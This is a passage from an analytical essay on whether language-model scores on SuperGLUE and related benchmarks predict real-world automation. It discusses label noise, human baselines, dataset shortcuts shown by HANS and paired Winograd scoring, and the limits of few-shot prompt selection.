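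Under these requirements, Wang and colleagues rejected QuAC, a set of conversations in which one person questions another about a text, because its format was too different from the rest. They rejected many medical datasets because the owners restrict access to them. They also rejected tasks on which people did poorly even after training, such as judging whether a question on the website Quora is sincere, or how much empathy and distress a reader felt at a news story. On the Quora task, people scored 66.7, slightly below BERT's 67.2.

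The SuperGLUE team also required agreement between people within tasks. For CB, where the task is to judge how committed a speaker is to a claim, the team kept only texts on which more than 80% of the original annotators had agreed. They used some of the excluded texts as practice material for the workers who set the human baseline, and described these texts as generally harder because they are more ambiguous. A model deployed in an office has to handle ambiguous messages too.

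Exclusions like these can outweigh the effect that Finnveden had in mind. In the email example, suppose that 5% of the pronouns, all previously counted as obvious, instead refer to something in an earlier conversation the model has not seen, and that it guesses right on half of them. The overall score falls from 99% to about 96.5%, and errors more than triple. A pronoun test built from self-contained sentences would not detect these extra errors.

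The crowd workers for ANLI chose questions in the most aggressive way, by writing statements until one fooled BERT or RoBERTa. For GPT-3, those questions were just a hard fixed test. The researcher pointed out that a true adversarial evaluation would have people search for GPT-3's own failures. Finnveden replied that enough rounds of such a search might produce questions that almost never come up in normal use. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) similarly warn in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, an audit of natural language understanding tests, that adding many adversarial questions can overemphasize rare events. An adversarial test can show whether a model has weaknesses, but its score is a poor estimate of how often they would matter.

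### Three complaints about SuperGLUE's tasks

The researcher said that almost every benchmark in the field has at least one of three problems, and grouped SuperGLUE's tasks by problem as follows.

| Problem | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The questions are probably easier than those real users would ask | Most reading and question-answering sets |
| The instructions are too unclear, or people's answers too inconsistent, for practical use | RTE, WiC, and probably MultiRC and BoolQ |
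| People agree on hard questions, but the task is too artificial and basic to be worth much | WSC, CB, COPA and BoolQ |

The researcher called the complaint about easy questions a rule of thumb. It is hard to know that a dataset is too easy until a model beats it but fails in other ways. A forecaster who makes this complaint only after a model beats a test could use it to dismiss any success.

The human scores partly support the complaint about inconsistency. People scored only 80.0 on WiC and 66.9 on MultiRC. They scored 93.6 on RTE, but that score combines five people's votes on each question, which hides much of the disagreement between them.

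Tasks that people find clear are clear partly because of how their examples were selected. The researcher observed that dataset builders often get high agreement by discarding the inputs people disagree about, as happened with CB. The discarded cases may be common in practice, and sometimes the right response is to say that the question has no single answer.

BoolQ appears in two rows that seem to contradict each other, since people cannot both agree and disagree about its answers. Its human score of 89.0 and the researcher's mention of low agreement suggest that it belongs with the noisy tasks. The researcher also named it as a possible exception to the scheme because its questions came from real searches, so progress on it is probably somewhat representative of progress on yes/no questions in Google search. But BoolQ is still narrower than real search, because it pairs each question with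 a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, while a search engine also gets questions that no paragraph answers.

The other exception was Quora Question Pairs, a GLUE task in which the model decides whether two questions posted on Quora mean the same thing. Quora needs to identify duplicates, so the test is close to a sample of work the company needs done. Models were already better than people at it when GLUE came out, although nobody had yet calculated the human score.

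The researcher suspected that turning a valuable piece of work into a faithful benchmark is typically a large part of the difficulty of automating it. Once such a benchmark exists, it may already be possible to automate the work, or doing so may need no great advance in machine learning. If so, the benchmarks that support the safest forecasts also give the least advance notice of automation.

### The noise ceiling

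Because of the noise ceiling, saying that a model has reached human level can be misleading. A benchmark score measures only how often the model's answers match the official ones, including official answers that are wrong or arbitrary.

Suppose that 90% of a test's questions are clear and 10% are unclear. People get every clear question right. On the unclear ones they match the official answer half the time. A model misses 2% of the clear questions but matches the official answer on 70% of the unclear ones. Out of 100 questions, the scores come out like this:

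| | Clear questions, out of 90 | Unclear questions, out of 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.0 | 5.0 | 95.0 |
| Model | 88.2 | 7.0 | 95.2 |

The model has passed the human baseline, yet it makes nearly two mistakes per hundred clear questions, where people make none. An employer whose work consists of clear questions would be worse off with the model than with people. To find this out, the employer would need to know which benchmark questions were unclear, because the total scores don't show it.

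The size of the hidden gap depends on how many questions are unclear. The model scores 20 points higher than people on the unclear tenth of the test, which gives it 2 points overall, enough to offset errors on 2.2% of the clear questions. A model that matched the official answer on every unclear question would gain 5 points overall and could miss more than one in twenty clear questions while still tying with people.

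A model can match arbitrary answers better than people do without understanding the questions any better. Suppose that 60% of people read a certain sentence one way and 40% read it the other way, and that a vote of five people sets the official answer. The more common reading will win about 68% of such votes. If a second group of five then votes to produce the human score, the two groups will agree about 57% of the time. A model that always gives the more common reading will match the official answer about 68% of the time. Fine-tuned models have a further advantage, because they can learn the annotators' habits from thousands of their answers.

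The researcher therefore distinguished a human-level score from human equivalence. A model equivalent to a person would be sensitive to everything that leads the person to choose one interpretation over another. In a standard test, these considerations look like noise, so a model that makes a reasonable guess among the plausible answers is hard to tell from a human.

Finnveden agreed that it would be much harder for a model to beat people on every question anyone could think of. He doubted that this matters much in practice, because people and models work so differently that each will be better at some things. By the time models are better at everything, they will already be far better at most things. He compared this to chess, where computers beat the best players in the 1990s, but anyone waiting for them to be better in every position would have dated their success at least twenty years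 too late. He thought it more useful to ask how reliable a model must be for typical jobs.

This is a reasonable answer to a demand for perfection, but it does not remove the noise ceiling. A chess game has a definite winner, so we can tell which player is stronger without agreeing on the best moves. On RTE, the official answers are the only measure of success, so a model with a human-level score could be better or worse than people on the clear questions. Finnveden's question about reliability is the right one for an employer, but a test with many unclear labels cannot answer it.

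### Why people disagree about entailment

Workers may give inconsistent answers because they are careless. If that were the only cause, collecting more answers would reveal the correct one, because random mistakes cancel out. Missing context might also cause inconsistency, in which case a longer passage should resolve it.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski examined both explanations in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). They found that the disagreements very often persisted as they collected more ratings and varied how much context people saw. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied five well-known entailment datasets, including RTE and SNLI, whose creators had reported high agreement. Overall agreement can be high even when people split quite evenly on a substantial minority of questions.

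Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that the uncertainty of the best models at the time did not match the uncertainty among people. A test with one official answer per question would not reveal this mismatch. The mismatch would matter in an office, where an assistant that notices a message has two readings can ask the sender which one they meant. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* argues that tests should require models to predict the whole range of plausible human judgements. For Ruth's email, a model might predict that most readers would take it as a refusal but some would think the afternoon still possible.

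The position paper *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) goes further and treats much of the variation as a normal feature of language. It argues that people may disagree because a sentence has several interpretations, and that researchers should study ambiguity in the text as a central cause of disagreement.

However, disagreement does not always mean that several answers are right. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* describes an attempt to collect entailment judgements about sentences that leave an activity unstated, such as "she began the book". The workers often disagreed because some of them had difficulty imagining a different scenario, but typically only one answer was correct. A careful model could be right on such questions when the human majority is wrong, and it would then lose points on a benchmark that used the majority's answers as its key.

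The findings all concern entailment or closely related judgements, so they apply most directly to RTE and CB. They give no estimate of how many questions in BoolQ or MultiRC are unclear.

### Where human baselines come from

Even on clear questions, a human baseline depends on who answered them and under what conditions. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated the human score on GLUE at 87.1 and called this conservative. Their non-expert workers learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples, and as of May 2019 their scores were still higher than the best models' on six of GLUE's nine tasks.

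The leading models had trained on far more data than the people whose score of 87.1 served as the human baseline on GLUE. To make the comparison fairer, Nangia and Bowman also trained BERT on small amounts of data, and concluded that classifying sentences from few examples remained a challenge for models of this kind. The model that passed 87.1 in the summer of 2019 had therefore outscored people who were only briefly trained on the tasks. People with a comparable amount of practice might have scored higher.

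Voting, by contrast, raises the human baseline. If five people each answer a question correctly 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. Most of SuperGLUE's human scores come from votes like this, so they measure the accuracy of a small group. An employer who wants to compare a model with one worker needs the individual scores, which are lower. The human score of 80 on WiC is an average of individual scores, so it is hard to compare with the others.

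Declerck and colleagues examined how the creators of each SuperGLUE task had measured human performance. By then the best systems outperformed people on six of ten measures, counting two extra diagnostic tests, and people ranked eighth overall. They found that on almost every task, people and models had answered different sets of questions. People had answered about a fifth of the WiC test and 3% of the BoolQ test. Testing people on a random subset favours neither side, but it makes small leads unreliable.

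The audit also found large differences in pay. Workers earned $23.75 an hour on the tasks that the SuperGLUE team ran, $17 on RTE and $3.60 on ReCoRD, and nobody reported the rate for MultiRC. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain some of the weaker human scores. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The poorly paid ReCoRD workers scored above 91 and the well-paid BoolQ workers scored 89, but the tasks are too different for this comparison to show whether pay affected the scores.

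The examples of bad official answers are more persuasive. In BoolQ, the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes, although the passage says shower gel is an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. In a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, the official answers are true for "Mass of the object" and false for "The object's mass". In WiC, one sentence describes a senator receiving severe criticism from an opponent and the other a politician receiving public criticism, and the official answer is that "criticism" has different meanings in the two.

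A careful reader will get all three questions wrong. A model that gets them right has either guessed or found some pattern in the data unrelated to the meaning. These examples show that the official answers limit what a score can mean. They don't show how large this limit is, because Declerck and colleagues looked for such cases only on tasks where human scores were suspiciously low and did not estimate how common they are.

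"What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?" concludes that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability in the systems of 2023. It adds that nobody could claim the opposite either, because no one had compared people and models under fair conditions. Passing the human baseline of 89.8 on SuperGLUE therefore has no special significance for a forecaster, since a score just above it is almost the same evidence about a model's ability to do other work as a score just below it.

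### How common these problems are

The review by Bean and colleagues suggests that many benchmarks newer than SuperGLUE share its faults. The reviewers searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 and used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. A team of 29 experts then read the rest and recorded how each of the 445 remaining benchmarks defined, sampled and scored the ability it was supposed to measure.

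Bean and colleagues, like Finnveden, treat the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. They found that 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their questions, and only 7.0% used it exclusively. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data, and another 27.0% did so in part. Deliberate selection from a defined range of tasks was more common, at 55.2%. This can be sound if the range matches the ability in question, but a standard error does not account for bias in the selection.

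The review gives an example of how convenient data can distort a result. Mathematics competitions such as AIME do not allow calculators, so their problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on those problems does not predict how it would do with larger numbers, where language models make more mistakes.

Few benchmarks were samples of real work in Wernimont and Campbell's sense. Less than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query from a request in plain English. About 41% included tasks that researchers had constructed for testing, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in invented conversations. Of the papers, 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

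These percentages are approximate because, as with RTE, human judges disagreed. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, so it may not cover the tests that matter most to laboratories today.

Bean and colleagues assess GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, as an example. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, despite some contamination. They are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning, and ask for a clearer account of how the scores relate to it.

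## How training on one benchmark inflates its score

The fine-tuned models that solved SuperGLUE had seen far more examples than the few that Finnveden's first premise allows. Training on thousands of examples from one dataset can raise a model's score on that dataset more than it improves the ability the test is meant to measure, because the examples share patterns that other language lacks.

### How fine-tuning teaches shortcuts

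Suppose that Amir's company fine-tunes a model on 5,000 old replies to meeting invitations, each with the label "accepts" or "declines". For every reply, training goes through the same steps:

1. The model reads the reply and gives each label a probability.
2. The training program computes the loss, a number that gets larger as the probability of the right label gets smaller.
3. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller.

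Suppose that 90% of the replies containing "but" are refusals, such as "I'd love to, but I'm away." Changing the weights so that "but" makes "declines" more likely lowers the loss on most of these replies. The loss depends only on the label, so a model that relies on "but" gets the same credit for a right answer as one that takes account of the whole sentence. Once relying on "but" gives mostly right answers, there is little pressure to learn anything better. The model may then label "I was going to be away, but the trip fell through" as a refusal.

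A pattern like this is a shortcut, a statistical regularity in a dataset that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. An ordinary test will not reveal it, because if the company holds back 500 of the old replies for testing, "but" will usually mean a refusal in those too.

Shortcuts are easier to learn when the task is narrow. If all the examples come from similar sources, follow one set of instructions and have two or three possible labels, a single pattern can hold across most of the dataset. If the company also trained the model to sort complaints, invoices and job applications, the word "but" would predict a single label less reliably.

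### Answering without reading the text

The answer to an entailment question should depend on both the text and the statement (the "hypothesis"). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple program to predict the answer using only the statement's words and pairs of neighbouring words. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, where always giving the most common answer scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it got 53.9% right, against 35.4% for the most common answer.

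The clues came from the way people had written the statements. For SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one statement that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A quick way to write a false statement is to add a negative, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. For true statements, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their sample answer for a caption about two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors." Length was also a clue, since half of the statements with at least 12 words were ones that "might be true".

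In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment with a neural network on ten datasets. The network beat always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, higher than the 80.6% of the best published system, which was given both parts of each question.

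On a dataset of pronoun problems, however, the network did no better than always guessing the most common label. The statements repeated the original sentence with a noun in place of the pronoun ("People raise dogs because dogs are obedient"), so they contained nearly everything a person would need to judge them. The network still couldn't identify the right reading, either from the meaning or from giveaways in the wording. The ten datasets did not include RTE, SuperGLUE's own entailment task, so these results don't show how many giveaways it contains.

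Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that programs shown only the statements also do well on entailment questions written by language models. Programs trained on one model's questions did much better on other models' questions than on SNLI, which suggests the models leave similar clues.

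These experiments show that shortcuts were available, but a good model might not use them. To check, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test questions into easy ones, which their word-based program had answered correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model relied partly on the same shortcuts, but does not prove it, because the hard questions may be harder for other reasons too, and 72.7% is still far above chance.

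Deleting the easy questions does not fully fix the problem either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the remaining statements with "no" will mostly have the other two labels, so the word becomes a new giveaway.

### Sentences on which word overlap misleads

A more direct test uses questions on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a dataset called HANS for this purpose. They suspected that models assume a statement follows from a text whenever the text contains all the statement's words. A model using this shortcut would correctly infer "The actor paid the judge" from "The judge was paid by the actor", but would also wrongly infer it from "The actor was paid by the judge".

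HANS covers this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. For each one, McCoy and colleagues generated 5,000 examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer and 5,000 on which it gives the wrong one. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI. BERT, the best of them, had scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. Its accuracy on HANS, where chance is 50%, was:

| The shortcut assumes that a statement follows if... | Example on which it fails | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
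|---|---|---|---|
| the text contains all its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| it is an unbroken run of words from the text | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the text | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT almost always answered that the statement followed. It was wrong on every example where the statement just swapped two people, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". A single average over these results would be about 55%, which could be mistaken for guessing.

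The difficulty of the sentences does not explain the pattern. Crowd workers scored 76% overall, but they did about equally well when the statement followed (75%) and when it did not (77%), and three linguists averaged 97%.

Models may learn the word-overlap shortcut because few MultiNLI training examples contradict it. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that support the shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In about half of the 261, the text contains a negation that the statement lacks, so a model can use that cue to classify them correctly without giving up the shortcut.

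McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 sentences of the HANS type to the training data, which increased its size by about 8%, and trained BERT again. It now scored 100% on all six parts of HANS. So BERT was able to make these distinctions, but the MultiNLI training data had rarely required it to.

But the new training also had narrow effects. In one version, the researchers included passive sentences that did not imply the statement but left out those that did. BERT then got all the missing kind wrong, perhaps because it had learned that passives never imply the statement. On another team's short comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog") where word overlap is misleading, the extra training raised accuracy from 28% to 73%, but on longer ones it raised accuracy only from 26% to 33%.

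### Contrast sets

HANS can only detect shortcuts that someone has already thought of. Contrast sets, which Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), avoid this limitation. An expert makes small edits to a question from an existing test, usually changing the right answer. A model counts as consistent on the set only if it answers every version correctly.

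A contrast set could start from Ruth's reply to the invitation for ten o'clock on Friday: "Friday is my daughter's graduation, but I'm free most of next week." An expert might change the ending to "but I'm free until noon", so that the reply is no longer a refusal. A model that relies on "but" or "graduation" will give both versions the same label and fail the set. The expert doesn't need to know which word the model relied on.

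The researcher who disputed Finnveden's argument recommended contrast sets for measuring something closer to human equivalence. He or she said that, for many tasks, models do much worse on contrast sets than on ordinary tests. Finnveden thought contrast sets were a fair challenge, but like adversarial tests, they don't show how often a model will fail in actual work.

### Scoring Winograd sentences in pairs

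Each Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a small edit. But researchers normally scored the two sentences separately, which lost much of the benefit of pairing them.

Some sentences also broke the rule against word association. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018), Paul Trichelair and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether association could give away the answer, and found 37 where it could. In one, Sam has broken his ankles and is walking with crutches, and "they" should be unnecessary in a month. "Unnecessary" goes with crutches much more naturally than with ankles. Trichelair and colleagues also proposed swapping the names in sentences that allow it. If Paul tries to call George and "he" wasn't successful, "he" is Paul, and after the swap the answer should change to George.

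Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, proposed giving credit for a schema only if the model gets both halves right. Their example is this pair:

- The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. A program that always picks the trophy scores 50% if each sentence is scored separately, and zero if a pair counts only when both answers are right. Random guessing scores 50% on separate sentences and 25% on pairs.

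Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on WinoGrande and tested it on 136 sentence pairs from the original Winograd set. It answered 89.7% of the individual sentences correctly (244 of 272) and got both sentences right in 79.4% of the pairs (108 of 136). In each of the other 28 pairs, it got exactly one sentence right. It therefore chose the same noun for both sentences, even though the changed word reversed the correct answer.

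The ten-point drop is not in itself evidence of a shortcut. A model that erred at random and got 89.7% of sentences right would get both sentences in a pair right about 80.5% of the time (0.897 × 0.897). On WinoGrande, the model with the ten-point drop scored 71.5% on separate sentences and 58.5% on pairs, which is better than random errors would produce. Paired scoring is useful mainly because it removes the credit a program gets by ignoring the changed word.

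The model did better on WinoGrande sentences whose paired sentence had been removed. It got 78.3% of the full set right but only 71.5% of the sentences still in pairs, which implies about 84% on the unpaired ones. This supports the criticism by Kocijan and colleagues that breaking up the pairs removed a safeguard.

Elazar and colleagues also used control sentences that should be impossible to answer. One version deletes both nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and another keeps only "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. On pairs, where chance is 25%, it scored as follows:

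| Test | Full sentences | Nouns deleted | Last part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 79.4% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| Winograd without the 37 associative sentences | 79.1% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| WinoGrande | 58.5% | 31.1% | 22.3% |

The original set therefore contains more clues unrelated to understanding the sentence than WinoGrande does. The model solved the trophy schema, among others, in both damaged forms, possibly because this famous example appeared in RoBERTa's pretraining data. But the model did far better on the full sentences than on the damaged ones, so such clues cannot account for most of its score.

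Fine-tuning can also raise a score by supplying facts that the test needs. One Winograd sentence has a ball crashing through a table "because it was made of steel". In a WinoGrande training example, the model must work out which of two properties, one steel and one wooden, was harder. A model may learn from this that steel is hard, which is real knowledge, but Elazar and colleagues doubt that it would also learn about styrofoam. They argue that common sense covers far too many facts for a training set to supply, so improvement from such training is weak evidence that a model knows the facts left out.

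### Three meanings of "gaming"

The researcher said that many ambitious datasets turn out to be gameable. People use "gameable" to mean at least three things, which need different checks.

Models learn shortcuts that nobody intended, such as BERT's reliance on overlapping words. New questions written by the same procedure contain the same patterns, so they will not expose these shortcuts. Researchers have to change the questions to break those patterns, as in HANS and contrast sets.

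A team tuning to a leaderboard tries many versions of a system and publishes the one with the best score, and some of that score will be luck. On the 273 Winograd sentences, a program that guesses has about a 5% chance of scoring above 55%, but the best of ten such programs has more than a one-in-three chance. *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) notes that the best single models had until recently scored only about 55%.

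The same thing happens with good systems. Suppose twenty models would each get 90% of all possible WSC questions right, and their errors are independent. On the 146 questions in SuperGLUE, the best of the twenty will typically score about 94%. On new questions of the same kind, that model would score about 90%.

Training on the test means that the training data included the test's questions, perhaps with their answers. A developer can do this deliberately, but it also happens by accident when a test is on the web. Testing the model on new questions exposes this too, because it cannot have memorized them.

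A forecaster who hears that a benchmark was gamed should therefore ask what happened. Leaderboard luck may add a few points to an otherwise trustworthy score, but a shortcut can leave the model without the tested ability altogether, even if every team behaved honestly.

### Whether larger models lose less

The early experiments used models that were weak by later standards, so one reply is that better models depend less on shortcuts. The experiments give this some support. On HANS sentences with misleading word overlap, BERT scored only 16%, but two older networks scored 1% and 2%. Elazar and colleagues also used a reworded version of the Winograd pairs to test models without fine-tuning. The smallest version of the ALBERT model scored 13%, and the largest scored 58%.

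*WinoWhat* later checked this by rewriting WinoGrande sentences so that the blank came at the end, without changing their meaning. A model that had solved the originals by understanding them should have scored about the same on the rewritten versions, but every model tested did worse. The table shows accuracy before and after paraphrasing for the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
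|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 70% → 58% | 77% → 67% |
| Llama 2 | 69% → 58% | 78% → 70% |
| Gemma 2 | 68% → 59% | 66% → 56% |
| OPT | 60% → 53% | 69% → 58% |
| Pythia | 54% → 53% | 63% → 52% |

The Llama results support the reply. The largest Llama 2 kept 20 of its 28 points above chance (50%) on the paraphrases, while the smallest kept only 8 of 19. The Pythia results count against it, because the largest Pythia beat the smallest by nine points on the original sentences but had no advantage on the paraphrases. The figures for the largest Gemma are hard to interpret, because its developers had reported 83.7% on WinoGrande, far above the 66% measured here.

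Memorization is unlikely to explain the drop, because *WinoWhat* found no complete copies of these questions in Pythia's training data and only 22 in Llama 1's. A more serious problem is that the scoring changed along with the wording. For the originals, the researchers filled the blank with each option and compared the probabilities the model gave to the words that followed. For the paraphrases, they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. They acknowledge that this could explain the drop, so some of it may not be due to shortcuts.

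The models tested in *WinoWhat* date from 2024 or earlier, and all are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Its results give some reason to think that stronger models' scores fall less when the wording changes, but they can't show whether the drop has since disappeared.

### The direction and size of the bias

A model learns a shortcut only if it helps on the training data, and the test questions usually come from the same source, so shortcuts raise the test score too. A fine-tuned model can therefore reach the human baseline before it has the ability that people use to reach it. A forecaster who assumes that both happen at the same time will expect automation too early.

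To correct for this, a forecaster would need to know how much of the score comes from shortcuts, which can't be determined from the score alone. Suppose a pattern in the wording gives the right answer to 67% of a test's questions, as it did on SNLI, and a model scores 90%. The model may have worked out all of its right answers from the meaning, or it may have used the pattern for 67% of the questions and the meaning for only another 23%. Any mix in between would produce the same score.

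BERT, for example, scored 84.1% on MultiNLI before the extra HANS training and 84.4% afterwards. The 0.3-point difference doesn't show that the first model failed almost every sentence with a misleading overlap, while the second got them all right. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight in training to questions a model can answer from the statement alone. Removing this weighting changed accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points.

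The size of the error also depends on the job. In MultiNLI, word overlap misleads in about 11% of the cases where it applies. BERT's accuracy on HANS was 95% where overlap pointed to the right answer and 16% where it misled. At those rates, it would get about 86% of the MultiNLI cases right. In a job where overlap misleads half the time, the same model would get about 55% right. If a company's future emails resemble its old ones closely enough, a shortcut may keep working for years, and the high test score would then be a fair guide to that one job.

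## Whether testing with few examples removes the inflation

Finnveden argued that a few-shot model gets too few examples to game a benchmark, so if it does well on all the benchmarks, its rules of thumb should also work on other tasks of similar difficulty. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 got 32 examples of each task.

A short calculation supports him. Suppose a pattern in the wording of a two-label dataset gives the right label 67% of the time. Over 5,000 training examples, it is right about 3,350 times, clearly more than the 2,500, give or take 35, expected from a useless pattern. Over 32 examples, it is right about 21 times, and a useless pattern does at least that well about once in 18 tries. Among a thousand useless patterns, about 55 would do so. A model therefore cannot learn which weak shortcut to use from a prompt with 32 examples, although it may have learned a shortcut earlier, from text in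 general.

### What the examples leave open

The researcher objected that a handful of examples cannot specify a task. Suppose Amir writes a prompt with ten replies to invitations, each labelled "accepts" or "declines", and the next reply is "Friday works if we can start at four." Ten labels with two possible values can distinguish at most 1,024 rules (2 to the power of 10). Far more rules are possible, and they differ on whether a conditional yes counts as an acceptance.

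A person would choose between them by thinking about why Amir wants the labels. If he wants to know which meetings he can put in the calendar, a conditional reply should not count as a yes. According to the researcher, GPT-3 can only predict how the prompt would continue. This works well when the most likely continuation is also the answer the user wants, so the model's performance depends on what the task has in common with text prediction.

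Earlier in the exchange, Finnveden had argued that a model which predicted human writing perfectly would perfectly model the average person in its training data, and could do any task about as well as that person. The researcher doubted that the data contain such a person, because nobody collected them by putting people in a room with random instructions and a couple of examples. Web text comes from a huge variety of processes, and it so rarely includes situations where somebody has to interpret a tricky instruction that a model gains almost nothing in training by learning to handle them. A developer could add many such situations on purpose, but the researcher thought this would be training on a massive number of tasks at once rather than language modelling.

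If the researcher was right, GPT-3 should have done well on tasks that resemble continuing a text and badly on others.

### GPT-3's scores, task by task

Brown and colleagues reported the following few-shot scores on SuperGLUE. Where a task has two measures, the table gives their mean.

| Task | GPT-3 | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | 90.7 | 91.5 | 0.8 |
| COPA | 92.0 | 100.0 | 8.0 |
| BoolQ | 76.4 | 89.0 | 12.6 |
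| MultiRC | 53.0 | 66.9 | 13.9 |
| WSC | 80.1 | 100.0 | 19.9 |
| RTE | 69.0 | 93.6 | 24.6 |
| WiC | 49.4 | 80.0 | 30.6 |
| CB | 63.8 | 97.4 | 33.6 |

The two best results, on COPA and ReCoRD, are on tasks close to text prediction. For multiple-choice questions like COPA's, the testers give the model the beginning of a text and compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible endings. In ReCoRD, the model fills in a missing name in a news story. In WiC, which is very different, the model judges whether a word is "used in the same way" in two sentences, such as one about an outfitter who equips a safari and one about an outfitter who sells walking boots. It has to continue the prompt with "yes" or "no", and it did no better than chance. Unclear official answers cannot explain this, since the best fine-tuned model scored 76.1 on the same test.

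GPT-3 was also weak on ANLI, whose questions people had written to fool other models. It scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds, where guessing gives 33%. Brown and colleagues noted that WiC, RTE, CB and ANLI all require comparing two pieces of text. They suggested that GPT-3 might do worse on such tasks because it processes text only from left to right, while models like BERT use the words on both sides. The weakness would then come from the network's design rather than from learning from found text.

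The spread is far too large to be sampling error. On the public development questions, GPT-3 got 93.0% of 100 COPA questions right and 51.4% of 638 WiC questions. The difference is about thirteen times its standard error. SuperGLUE's questions therefore do not behave like one large sample of what the model could do. For a forecast about a new task, they are closer to a sample of eight, one for each task. GPT-3's eight scores average 71.8 with a standard deviation of 16 points, so a ninth task chosen in the same way could plausibly come out anywhere from about 40 to 100. (This is rough, because the tasks use different measures.)

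The spread in scores shows that a partly solved suite can mislead forecasters. In 2020, a forecaster looking at COPA would have been hopeful about the scheduling assistant, even though deciding whether Ruth has turned down Friday is much closer to RTE. The spread does not refute Finnveden's conclusion, which he limited to a model that does well on nearly everything.

### Choosing the prompt

The researcher had warned that choosing representative prompts would replace choosing a representative training set. GPT-3's prompt for WSC, for instance, began with a heading for a final exam with an answer key, perhaps because text under such a heading is likely to contain correct answers. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings for WiC, but none worked well. When a test had separate development questions, they also tried different numbers of examples on those and used the best number for the final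 test.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call few-shot learning "tuned" when the prompt contains few examples but the developers used many more to design it. In "true" few-shot learning, developers make every such decision using only the few examples they are given, as an employer with only five old emails would have to.

To measure the difference, Perez and colleagues used a test of factual recall called LAMA. It covers 41 relations, such as a person's birthplace, and they had about a dozen wordings for each. They gave nine models, including GPT-3, five examples per relation and chose a wording by cross-validation:

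1. Hide one of the five examples and put the other four in the prompt.
2. Record how much probability the model gives to the right answer for the hidden example.
3. do the same for each of the other examples and for every order of the examples, and average the results.
4. Repeat for every wording and keep the one with the best average.

The wordings chosen in this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best wording and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. In about a quarter of cases, the chosen wording scored around 13 points below average. More examples did not clearly help, even when Perez and colleagues gave the smaller models 40.

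The results were similar on RTE, CB and WiC. Perez and colleagues also tested ADAPET, then the best few-shot system on SuperGLUE, which fine-tunes a small model on 32 examples per task. It averaged 77.3 with settings chosen on large validation sets and about 73 with settings chosen from the 32 examples alone. The lower score put it below two older systems it had appeared to beat.

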